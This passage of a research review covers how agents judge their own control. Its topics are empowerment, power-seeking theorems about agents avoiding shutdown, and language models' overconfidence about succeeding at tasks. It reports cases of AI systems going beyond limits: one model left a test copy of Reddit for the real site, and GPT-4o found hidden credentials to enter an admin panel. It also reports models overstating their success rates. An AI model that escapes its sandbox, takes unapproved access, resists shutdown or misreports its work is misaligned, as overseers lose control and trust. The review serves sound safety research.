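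The size of the penalty is also uncertain, because it is 0.1 per action in Shahid's text but 2 in the figure showing the grid. An agent at the centre of the trap needs three moves to get out, so it would lose either 0.3 or 6 points by leaving. It should leave either way, because every action is penalised and it would lose more by staying. But the larger penalty would distort its early estimates far more, so without knowing which value is correct, it is hard to judge how easily an ordinary agent falls into this kind of passivity.

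### How much caution is too much?

In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) simulated agents whose caution comes from a separate fear system, which learns how much pain to expect in each place and pushes the agent to withdraw. An ordinary learning system estimates the value of each action from rewards and punishments together. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much fear influences the final choice.

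The agents had to reach a goal in a grid with painful squares. As ω rose from 0.1 to 0.5, they suffered less pain over 1,000 episodes but took more steps. At 0.9, they did badly on both measures. They avoided pain so strongly that they took a very long time to find the goal, and during that time they kept landing on painful squares because their moves sometimes went astray.

Caution can also stop an agent from learning about larger rewards. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, but the path to the right passed through squares with a pain of at least 0.5. Agents without fear went to each side about equally often. As ω increased, agents went right less often and learned less about the larger reward.

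Mahajan and colleagues then let ω vary with the agent's recent prediction errors. The agent was cautious at first, when its predictions were often wrong, and became bolder as they improved. It needed far fewer steps than the agent with ω fixed at 0.5 and suffered only slightly more pain. Its ω levelled off at 0.42 instead of falling to zero, because 10% of its moves went astray however much it learned.

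However, prediction errors are an imperfect guide to control. The pilot from the first section who flies a fixed route is perfectly predictable, so an agent would stop being cautious with him even though it can't change where he goes. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) describes an earlier method by Gehring and Precup that defines "controllability" as small prediction errors, which would give an agent high control even in an empty room where nothing happens.

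Mahajan and colleagues tested whether people adjust their caution in the same way by having 28 people face jellyfish in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, they could touch the jellyfish or pull back, and the wrong choice was more likely to bring a painful shock. But in the first half of the experiment, two of the four kinds of jellyfish gave shocks half the time whatever people did. In the second half, the right choice avoided shocks from these jellyfish 80% of the time.

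Direct measures of people's choices and reaction times showed no significant effect of fear. But a model in which fear's influence followed recent prediction errors fitted the data better than one in which it stayed constant. This is modest evidence because uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so people may have become bolder from practice or from getting used to the shocks. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include jellyfish that become less predictable over time.

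## What do agents that maximise their own control do when they measure it wrongly?

For most agents, control is only a means to reward, but some researchers build agents that seek control for its own sake. If such an agent misjudges its control, it is wrong about both its goal and how to reach it.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed the measure that many of these agents use. They were looking for what sugar does for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and their answer was that each gives its owner more options. Counting possible actions isn't enough, though, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the world as a communication channel that carries messages from an agent's actions to its sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

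$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;\,S' \mid s)$$

Here A is an action or a sequence of actions, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and s is the agent's current state. I is the mutual information from the first section, maximised over every pattern of choices the agent could make.

Suppose four moves lead to four different places. The place reveals which move the agent made, so the agent has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. Now suppose a switch has two settings, and the lamp ends up in the wrong state 10% of the time with either one. Someone who knows the setting still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, which leaves 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of empowerment. If each of four levers instead sends the agent to one of four places at random, the agent may visit all four places, but its empowerment is 0. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) explicitly distinguishes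 the effect of intentional control, which empowerment measures, from the variety that randomness produces.

Control that an agent can't perceive doesn't count either. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can make a particular neuron in her own brain fire. A neurosurgeon might notice the neuron firing, but if the person never senses any result, this ability adds nothing to her empowerment.

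### Believing in the levers

An agent might have a choice between staying in a hallway with two reliable exits, where its empowerment is 1 bit, and going to the room with the four random levers. If it wrongly believes that each lever leads to a different place, it will estimate 2 bits for the room and go there. In an introduction also called *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out that an agent can only approximate its empowerment, and that a poor model of the world will skew the result.

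Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so once this agent is in the room, it has no reason to pull a lever. It could stay there indefinitely without collecting any evidence against its belief, whereas the optimist that tried the venture learned from its failures. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment isn't designed to make agents explore, and that an agent with a high estimate is satisfied even if it knows little about its surroundings.

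An agent that does pull the levers can still be misled by a small sample. Suppose it pulls each lever once and assumes the lever will always do the same thing. The four levers will usually have led to two or three different places by luck, so the agent will estimate its empowerment at 1.4 bits on average. After 25 pulls of each lever, an agent that uses the observed frequencies will still estimate about 0.1 bits.

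A more cautious way of learning can make an agent underestimate its empowerment instead. In one of their artificial worlds, Little and Sommer had agents start with one imaginary observation of every possible result. An agent that learns this way about four perfectly reliable moves will estimate its empowerment at only 0.08 bits after trying each move once, and 0.91 bits after trying each ten times. The true value is 2 bits. An agent that avoids places with low empowerment might leave long before it has tried each move ten times.

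### Where empowerment leads

When there is no randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues describe a 10 × 10 maze in which an agent looks five steps ahead. Its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, where it can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore moves from dead ends to well-connected parts of the maze.

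The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks and what it can sense. If it looks only one step ahead, a locked room can seem as good as an open field. If it looks 100 steps ahead, it can reach every square from any other within that many steps, so it has no reason to prefer one. When there is a box the agent can push, its empowerment is higher near the box only if it can see the box, even though it can push the box either way.

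*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid. The taxi's empowerment over three steps is higher near a waiting passenger, because picking someone up is another way to affect the world, and higher near the destination once the passenger is in the car. The taxi would need to visit the same places to deliver passengers, though nobody gave it that goal. But Salge and colleagues warn that an agent won't seek out the state its designer wants unless that state is highly empowered.

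*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* found that interacting with an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict lowers a simulated agent's empowerment, so agents that maximise empowerment avoid collisions. But a neighbour who follows a strict rule will seem random to an agent that hasn't learned the rule, and that agent may keep away from someone it could easily have influenced.

### Plans that can't react

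An agent can underestimate its empowerment even if it knows exactly how the world works. Many methods consider only open-loop plans, which are fixed sequences of actions that the agent would carry out without observing the results along the way. They leave out closed-loop plans, in which each action can depend on the current state. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) made it possible to estimate empowerment in much larger problems, but it used open-loop plans.

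Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, used a "dangerous" grid world to show what can go wrong. It consists of an open square connected to a narrow corridor, and the square's cells alternate like a chessboard's. On one colour the agent can safely move only left or right, and on the other only up or down. Any other action sends it to the far end of the corridor, where it gets stuck for a long time. Safe moves also sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was.

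Suppose one safe move in ten fails. An agent that follows a fixed plan of alternating horizontal and vertical moves will make a wrong move as soon as one of them fails. With a six-move plan, it has a 41% chance of getting stuck. An agent that looks where it is before each move will never get stuck.

Gregor and colleagues calculated open-loop empowerment exactly for plans of up to six moves. It was highest in the corridor, and in the square it fell as the plans got longer. An agent that used this measure would therefore stay in the corridor, even though it could move around the square safely. Its error resembles the self-doubt of the anxious agents in Zorowitz and colleagues' simulations.

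The team also trained agents of both kinds in ordinary grids where the environment pushed them in random directions:

| Grid | Steps | States reached reliably, open loop | States reached reliably, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 6 × 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 15 × 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

Salge and colleagues had expected feedback to make little difference in most situations. These results suggest that it matters a great deal in noisy ones, though the exact figures may be unreliable. The agents in the table learned with the second of Gregor and colleagues' two algorithms, and *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) showed that its reward is biased when the environment is random. The calculation for the dangerous grid didn't use this algorithm, so it doesn't have this problem.

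### Learning to recognise one's own effects

Computing the exact capacity of a channel is "notoriously expensive", as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) puts it. Gregor and colleagues' first algorithm therefore uses a shortcut. The agent picks one of N options at random, where an option is a way of behaving that ends in some final state. A second part of the program sees the final state and guesses which option the agent picked. The estimate of empowerment is

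$$\log_2 N + \text{average of } \log_2 q$$

where q is the probability that the guesser gave to the correct option. Suppose there are four options, and each leads to a different place. If the guesser is always certain and correct, the estimate is 2 bits. If it gives the correct option a probability of 70%, the estimate is 1.49 bits, and if it has learned nothing and gives every option 25%, the estimate is 0. The formula is a lower bound: on average it can't exceed the true information, but it can fall well below it.

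An agent that maximises the estimate therefore learns to avoid new areas. When it enters one, the guesser hasn't yet learned what the options do there, so its guesses are poor and the agent gets a low reward. Gregor and colleagues found that their first algorithm described familiar areas well but failed to explore new ones.

The second algorithm guesses individual actions instead of options, so it can learn even from random behaviour. In a 6 × 6 grid with three blocks, the agent first learned to move around and then to push the blocks. By the end, its estimated empowerment corresponded to about 1,200 reachable states. The agent also ignored irrelevant randomness. In a test where it could change which two digits appeared in an image but not the handwriting, it achieved the equivalent of 99.5 states, out of 100 possible pairs of digits.

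Other researchers drop the maximum from the definition and measure how much information an agent's actual choices carry. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) calls this effective empowerment. It measures the control an agent exerts, which may be much less than the control available to it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent trained to maximise effective empowerment could stay in a small area and switch between the many states it can reach there.

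### Do people value control for itself?

Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, tested whether people prefer situations in which their choices make a difference. They had 24 students play slot machines that gave blue, green or red tokens. Before each set of six plays, the students chose between two rooms with two machines each. In one kind of room the machines were identical, so both might give green tokens 70% of the time and red ones 30%, for example. In the other kind, one machine gave mostly green tokens and the other mostly blue.

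The researchers called the difference between the two machines, measured in bits, instrumental divergence. It was 0 for identical machines and 0.7 for different ones. These values are also the empowerment each room offers over one play. In the room with different machines, a blue or green token shows which machine the student chose, but a red one, which comes up 30% of the time, could have come from either.

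In the main comparison, blue and green tokens were worth $2 and red ones $1, so every machine paid the same on average. The students still chose the room with different machines much more often than chance. In a second experiment, with another 24 students, either the student or a computer played the machines in the chosen room. Students preferred the room with different machines only when they could play the machines themselves. This suggests they weren't just attracted by a greater variety of colours.

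But someone who cared only about money also had a reason to choose that room. The token values changed several times, and the students learned of each change only after committing to a room. After some changes, one machine in the room paid an average of $2.30 per play and the other paid $1.60. A student with access to both could use the better one, while a student with two identical machines might be stuck with the worse kind. The computer alternated between the two machines, which would earn an average of $1.95. A desire for money could therefore explain the results of both experiments. The money was also imaginary, and Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might have been weaker, or absent, if the values had never changed.

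The students had practised until they knew the odds, so the control they preferred was real. They were also less keen to play for themselves when the machines were identical. This fits Klusowski and colleagues' finding that people don't think they are luckier when they make a choice that changes nothing.

Brändle and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar motive in players of a video game about combining elements to make new ones. Players favoured combinations that seemed likely to produce elements with many further uses. They couldn't know these uses in advance, so they were acting on the options they perceived. But making new elements is also the point of the game, so it is hard to tell whether players valued having options or just wanted to do well.

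### Giving control to someone else

An assistant built to help a person usually has to infer what she wants, and it may guess wrong. Du and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the assistant could instead increase her empowerment, so that she can reach more states and choose for herself which one to pursue.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and Tuyls (2025) applied this idea to language models that help people write code. They argue that current training encourages assistants to finish tasks by themselves, when assistants should leave important decisions to people. An assistant that completes a line of code with only one sensible ending takes no choice away from the programmer, but one that picks among four equally good endings takes away 2 bits of choice. The researchers' method trains on existing text alone, without human feedback. On difficult problems, it raised a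 simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Tests with a simulated programmer can't show whether real programmers would feel more in control.

This approach depends on an accurate estimate of the person's control, and both versions of empowerment can get it wrong. The original version assumes that she can make the best use of every option. Suppose an assistant replaces a four-setting dial with a panel that has 1,024 combinations. If every combination has a different effect, her calculated empowerment rises from 2 bits to 10. But if she can't learn to use the panel, she loses the control the dial gave her. Gregor and colleagues likewise argue that a possibility is useless to an artificial agent that can't learn how to realise it.

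Effective empowerment avoids this mistake because it is calculated from what she actually does, but it can undervalue options she rarely uses. Suppose a building has four doors that lead to different places, and she uses the front door 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Her effective empowerment is only 0.24 bits. An assistant that relied on this figure would see little harm in locking the other three doors, even if one of them is the fire exit.

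Some methods leave actions out of the calculation. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes one from 2022 that maximises the number of choices available to the other agent, calculated from that agent's states alone. This is simpler, but counting only states could give the room with the random levers a high score even though the agent has little freedom there.

An assistant can also do harm if it considers only one person's control. If it moves a box from that person's doorway to a neighbour's, it increases the person's empowerment but reduces the neighbour's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* addresses this problem and uses a fall in empowerment as a sign of lost agency.

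### Measuring the empowerment of language models

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how much control language models exert when they act as agents. Their method, EELMA, learns to predict what the agent will observe later, both from its current observation alone and from that observation plus its action. The estimate of control depends on how much including the action improves the prediction, similar to the comparison between "actor" and "spectator" in Ligneul and colleagues' model.

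Control is harder to measure in text, because the same situation can be described in many ways. A method that counts observations treats every new wording as a new state. In a simple grid game, rewording the observations reduced such a method's estimate from 0.134 bits to 0.011. EELMA, which represents similar descriptions in similar ways, gave 0.155. But in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, it gave only 0.025 bits for reworded observations, when the true value was 0.295.

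In both games, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. When Song and colleagues stopped telling the models to reason before acting, effective empowerment in the grid game fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01. The agents then used almost none of the control available to them, although the game offered as much as before.

The researchers then tested older models, including GPT-4o and o3, on four websites built for testing. Empowerment was closely correlated with reward on three of them, but not on the fourth, a shopping site where the tasks also required reasoning about prices. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, had high empowerment on a copy of Reddit despite doing badly at the tasks. In 43 of its 106 attempts, it had left the copy for external websites, including the real Reddit, where it reached many states unrelated to its task.

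A customer-service test with three models of different sizes gave a similar result. On airline tasks, larger models had higher empowerment and earned more reward. On retail tasks, where all three nearly always failed, the smaller models had higher empowerment because they kept inventing invalid commands, and different commands produced different error messages. Unlike the random levers, these commands had predictable effects, but the effects were useless for the task.

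Song and colleagues also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to estimate empowerment from a summary of what had happened in each state of the two games. They report that its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high. Much of this error may come from the prompt, which called for a score from 0 to 10 and gave 3.25 and 4.80 as examples of good answers. The true averages were 0.134 bits in the grid game and 0.295 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that gave every state a score of about 3 would therefore appear to be roughly 10 to 25 times too high, even if it did not overestimate the agent's control.

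The last experiment tested whether empowerment could reveal when an agent gains new access. GPT-4o had to find a username and password on a hidden page and use them to log in to a shop's administration panel. It succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Average estimated empowerment was 0.268 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the estimate for invalid details was off by at least 0.094 bits, about a third of the estimate for valid ones. The difference between valid and invalid entries was still clear. Song and colleagues suggest using such estimates to screen for agents that take control of systems, but they note that an agent with high empowerment isn't necessarily seeking power.

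## Does an agent that believes it has more control seek more power?

An agent built to maximise empowerment pursues control because its designers gave it that goal. Some researchers expect agents with different goals to pursue power as well, as a means to those goals. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee after someone has switched it off, and a charity can do more good with more money. Carlsmith argues informally in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that agents that plan strategically will by default have an incentive to gain and keep power, because it helps them achieve their objectives. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different goals favour the same means.

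### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the argument mathematically. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can't come back. One door leads to a single room and the other to three, and the agent cares only about which room it ends up in. An observer who has no idea which room the agent likes best should expect a 75% chance that it chooses the door to the three rooms.

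The theorem generalises this kind of counting. If a larger set of options contains a copy of a smaller one, any assignment of rewards to states that makes the smaller set better can be reversed by swapping the rewards between matching states. So among all the ways of shuffling the same rewards, at least as many favour the larger set as the smaller one. Shutdown is often a single state with no exit, which is about the smallest possible set of options. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise their average reward will tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most possible reward functions favour staying away from the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

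They define the power of a state as the reward a perfect agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

V* is the value of the state if the agent always takes the best action from there. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

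More power in this sense doesn't always make an action more likely to be the best one. In one of their examples, one route leads to a position with three possible destinations (power 3/4), and another to a position with only two of them (power 2/3). In two cases out of three, the agent's favourite destination is one of those two, so going through the more powerful position is a detour.

The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally in a world it knows. Turner and colleagues caution that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that agents lack some information in most real tasks, so the theorem doesn't prove that advanced AI systems will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes part of the assumption. It shows that the tendency to seek power also holds for any agent whose decisions depend on the expected utility of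 outcomes, and for many other ways of deciding.

Turner and colleagues point out that some course of action would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they therefore redefine power using the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, an agent can reach two destinations by going left and three by going right, but two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are random between 0 and 1, a perfect agent has a power of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that can't find the two special actions has a power of only 1/2 on the right, so it has more power on the left.

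An agent that wrongly believed it could find those actions would rate the right side at 3/4. It would tend to go right to gain power, but would lose power by doing so.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and probably fail. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires considering the drawbacks of trying and the chance of success, as well as the benefits of succeeding.

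Gallow asks what a rational agent would choose if its desires were random. In a single choice between two acts, it's equally likely to prefer either. Biases appear only when there are more acts or later choices. The agent is then more likely than chance to keep its present desires, to pick acts that lead to more choices later, and to pick acts with less uncertain outcomes. None of these is quite a bias towards power or even survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, the bias towards later choices makes it more likely to play.

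The bias against chance depends on the agent's beliefs, because Gallow measures how much an act leaves to chance with the agent's own probabilities. If it desires every outcome to a degree drawn from the same bell curve, its expected utility for an act has a spread proportional to

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where pᵢ is the probability it gives to each outcome. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and 0.5 for an act with four equally likely results. Suppose there are three acts and each really has four equally likely results of its own. An accurate agent will choose each act a third of the time. If the agent wrongly believes that one of them has a certain result, it will choose that act about 40% of the time. So overestimated control does make an act more attractive on average, but the effect is modest and applies to gardening as much as to seizing power. The act is also more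 likely to look like the worst of the three.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the original argument. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

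However, most real choices involve trade-offs, which may make it impossible to say which position has more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three at a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any one of them to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth should choose the first position, which guarantees an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. An observer can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

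Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive of behaviour for agents with "a good shot" at absolute or nearly absolute power, since being able to bring about any outcome is useful for any goal. It is much less predictive in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet life.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further and argues that counting goals reveals little about any particular agent. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that correctly predicts what agents would do, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if the prediction is bad because a sensible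 agent would see Dreamland as little different from being shut down, then counting states is also a poor reason to expect agents to resist shutdown.

This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, though it doesn't show that the mathematics is wrong. Thorstad also points out that agents have several goals at once. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but robbing a bank would conflict with others. Even an agent that wants some power may therefore not want it enough to harm anyone.

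### When is a bid for power worth making?

Tarsney's condition concerns what an agent can actually achieve. But an agent decides whether to try based on what it believes it can achieve, so an agent with poor prospects may still try. The calculations in the rest of this section use invented values to illustrate how such a mistake could matter.

Suppose an agent can keep its present position or make a bid for power, which either succeeds or fails. The bid is worth making if

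$$\text{believed chance of success} > \frac{\text{status quo} - \text{failure}}{\text{success} - \text{failure}}$$

If the status quo is worth 0.6, failure 0 and success 1, an agent should bid for more power only if its chance of success is above 0.6. An agent with a true chance of 0.3 should stay where it is. If it believes its chance is 0.7, it will make the bid, fail 70% of the time and end up with 0.3 on average instead of 0.6. An agent with a true chance of 0.7 that believes its chance is 0.3 will never try, and will end up with 0.6 instead of an average of 0.7.

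Gallow's point fits into the formula. If the attempt itself lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 whether or not it works, the threshold rises to 0.7, and a believed chance of 0.7 no longer justifies the attempt. The threshold also depends on how good the agent thinks its present position is. If the agent overestimates its control and therefore values the status quo at 0.8 instead of 0.6, it needs a believed chance above 0.8, even without the 0.1 loss. General overconfidence can therefore make an agent less likely to bid for power, if it inflates what the agent expects to achieve without power more than what it expects to achieve with it.

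Agents that bid for power may overestimate their chances even if agents in general do not. Suppose that a bid is worth making only if its chance of success is above 0.6, and that many agents each have a true chance of 0.5 but estimates spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. The average estimate is correct and none of the agents should bid, but the quarter with estimates above 0.6 will, all of them overconfident. Anyone who studied only those agents would be wrong to conclude that agents in general overestimate their control.

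The closest human evidence comes from the market-entry games, where players can risk a sure $10 for a chance at a larger prize. Camerer and Lovallo's participants entered too often when their skill decided the ranking, as the threshold would predict for people who overrate their chances, but Danková and Servátka found a much smaller effect. Both experiments used money as the prize, so neither shows that people make bids for power in the same way.

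### What is another option worth?

Power often means having more options, and an option is worth having only if the agent expects to use it well. Suppose each option is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, independently of the others, and the agent sees these values before it chooses. One option is worth 0.5 on average. With two, there is a 75% chance that at least one is worth 1, so an agent that is sure it will choose well values the pair at 0.75.

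An agent that doubts its later choices will see less value in the second option. Under the best-worst rule used earlier to simulate anxiety, it expects to pick the best option with weight w and the worst with weight 1 − w. The worse of the two options is worth 0.25 on average, so the pair is worth

$$0.75w + 0.25(1-w) = 0.25 + 0.5w$$

This exceeds 0.5 only if w is above 0.5. Below that, the agent would rather have one option than two, and more options only make things worse:

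| Number of options | w = 1 | w = 0.9 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An agent that chooses at random but believes it always chooses well would give up as much as 0.25 in value for a second option that is worth nothing to it. This is the clearest way that overestimating its control can lead an agent to accumulate power it can't use.

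An agent that trusts its choices wants more options, but one that wrongly thinks it can determine the outcome of any option has no reason to accumulate them. If it thinks it can make any option worth 1, it already values a single option at 1, and a second adds nothing.

### Do people want choices for their own sake?

People seem to like having options. In *The Inherent Reward of Choice* (2011), participants preferred cues that signaled a later choice to cues that signaled none. According to *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, people and animals prefer situations with a choice even when choosing takes more effort and brings no better outcome. People also prefer to choose even when they can only lose money.

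Monkeys behave similarly in experiments reviewed in *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (2023). They preferred choosing the order of their tasks to having a computer set it, even when the computer copied an order they had chosen before. In another experiment, capuchin monkeys chose between two icons with the same overall rate of reward but different levels of risk. Whichever icon a monkey didn't choose shrank and would eventually disappear. The monkeys occasionally picked the icon they liked less, which kept it available.

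The calculation above suggests that people might value choices because they expect to pick something better. *Intrinsic motivation for choice* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) tested this by making the best available reward the same with or without a choice. Participants first learned how often each image paid. Then, on each trial, they could choose between two images themselves or let the computer select a third image.

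The 58 people in the first experiment chose for themselves in 64% of trials. They did so in 66% of trials even when the computer's image always paid, one of their own two images always paid, and the other never did. Choosing could not earn them more in that condition, and they earned slightly less because they occasionally picked the wrong image. An agent that was sure of choosing well would have been indifferent, and one that distrusted its later choices would have let the computer choose.

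In a second experiment, with 36 people, the better of the two free images paid 75% of the time, and the researchers raised the rate for the computer's image:

| Computer's image pays | Trials in which people chose for themselves |
|---|---|
| 75% | 68% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 95% | 39% |

On average, people were indifferent when the computer's image paid 88% of the time, so they would accept a chance of winning about 13 percentage points lower in order to choose for themselves. When asked how often each image paid, they were equally accurate for the free and the forced images, so an illusion about the odds doesn't explain the preference. An agent that prefers to choose can therefore seek options even when it isn't wrong about its control, as with the people who liked to bet on themselves.

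There is also some evidence for the pessimistic side of the calculation. When Munuera and colleagues fitted models to each person's choices, 28% of participants appeared to give weight to the worst result that could follow a free choice. These people cared less about free choice as the risk increased, roughly as the best-worst rule predicts. If the rule also describes anxiety correctly, anxious people should care less about free choice than others do, or even avoid it. Measuring anxiety and w in the same people would be a good test of this.

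### Who keeps the most in reserve?

Resources also let an agent try again after it fails. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, one success is enough, and the attempts are independent. A spare attempt helps only if the original fails and the spare works, so it adds

$$p(1-p)$$

to the chance of success. This is largest at p = 0.5, where a spare adds 0.25. At p = 0.95 it adds less than 0.05, because the agent will probably not need it. At p = 0.05 it also adds less than 0.05, because the spare will probably fail as well. If success is worth 1 and a spare costs 0.1, only an agent that puts its chance between about 0.11 and 0.89 will buy one. Very confident agents and very hopeless agents therefore keep the least in reserve.

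The effect of an error depends on the agent's true chance of success. An agent that believes its chance is 0.5 when it is really 0.05 will buy spares that are nearly useless, while one that believes its chance is 0.95 when it is really 0.5 will go without spares it badly needs.

If spares are cheap, most of the hoarding comes from agents with low confidence. The mth spare adds p(1 − p)ᵐ, so one can work out how many are worth buying in advance at a cost of 0.01 each:

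| Believed chance per attempt | Value of the first spare | Spares worth buying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.995 | 0.005 | 0 |

Across most of this range, a more confident agent hoards less. Agents hoard the most when they seriously doubt that any single attempt will work but still think they will succeed with enough attempts.

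The reason for the doubt matters too. Doubt about its own execution can lead an agent to hoard resources in cases where doubt about whether the plan can work at all would not. An archer who hits the target half the time has good reason to carry a second arrow, since it may hit if the first misses. If she is instead sure of her aim but thinks there is an even chance that the target is out of range, her first arrow still has a 50% chance of hitting, but a second adds nothing because it would fall short whenever the first did.

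The experiments described so far offer little evidence about reserves. The capuchins kept an option they liked less, but nobody varied how much control the monkeys thought they had.

### Amplifiers and substitutes

An agent that overestimates its control may seek more or fewer resources, depending on what the resources do. Some amplify the agent's control, as authority does for a manager who believes she makes good decisions. Others substitute for it, as savings do for someone who doubts he can keep his job. An agent that believes it has more control should want more of the resources that amplify control and fewer of those that substitute for it.

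The venture from the beginning of this report shows how the same error can have opposite effects. The venture pays 4 if it succeeds, which has probability 0.2 + 0.8k, and the safe option pays 1. A licence that lets the agent take a second venture in place of another safe option is worth 3.2k − 0.2. Insurance that pays 1 if the original venture fails is worth 0.8 − 0.8k. An agent that overestimates k therefore overvalues the licence and undervalues the insurance.

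| | True control (k = 0.5) | Believed control (k = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for a second venture | 1.40 | 2.68 |
| Insurance against failure | 0.40 | 0.08 |

If the licence and the insurance each cost 1, both the accurate agent and the overconfident agent would buy the licence. If the licence cost 2, only the overconfident agent would buy it, and if the insurance cost 0.2, only the accurate agent would buy it.

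Sloof and von Siemens found that people paid more for authority when they thought it would improve their chances. This supports the prediction about amplifiers, but it is only a correlation.

The best evidence that autonomy can substitute for power is Lammers and colleagues' finding that people who gained autonomy wanted less power. But those studies didn't measure whether people judged their freedom correctly, so they don't show that overestimating it would have the same effect.

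Money can be an amplifier or a substitute, since the same savings can fund a venture or cover its failure. So an observer who sees an agent accumulate money can't tell whether the agent is overconfident or afraid. Offering the agent a licence and insurance separately would help distinguish the two, provided the observer also measured the agent's taste for risk.

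## Do language models judge their own control accurately?

Researchers can read a simulated agent's belief about its control from its code. With a language model, they have to ask for the belief or infer it from how the model learns. Most ask the model how likely it is to complete a task. Programming tasks suit this because automatic tests can check whether the model succeeded.

### Forecasts of success

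Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were still better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

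Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks that involved large changes to existing software. After an agent finished, another copy of the same model read the work and estimated the chance that it was correct. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built statistical models of investment returns and estimated the chance that these models would beat a simple historical average on later data.

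| Agent | What it forecast | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Its code is correct | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Its code is correct | 77% | 22% |
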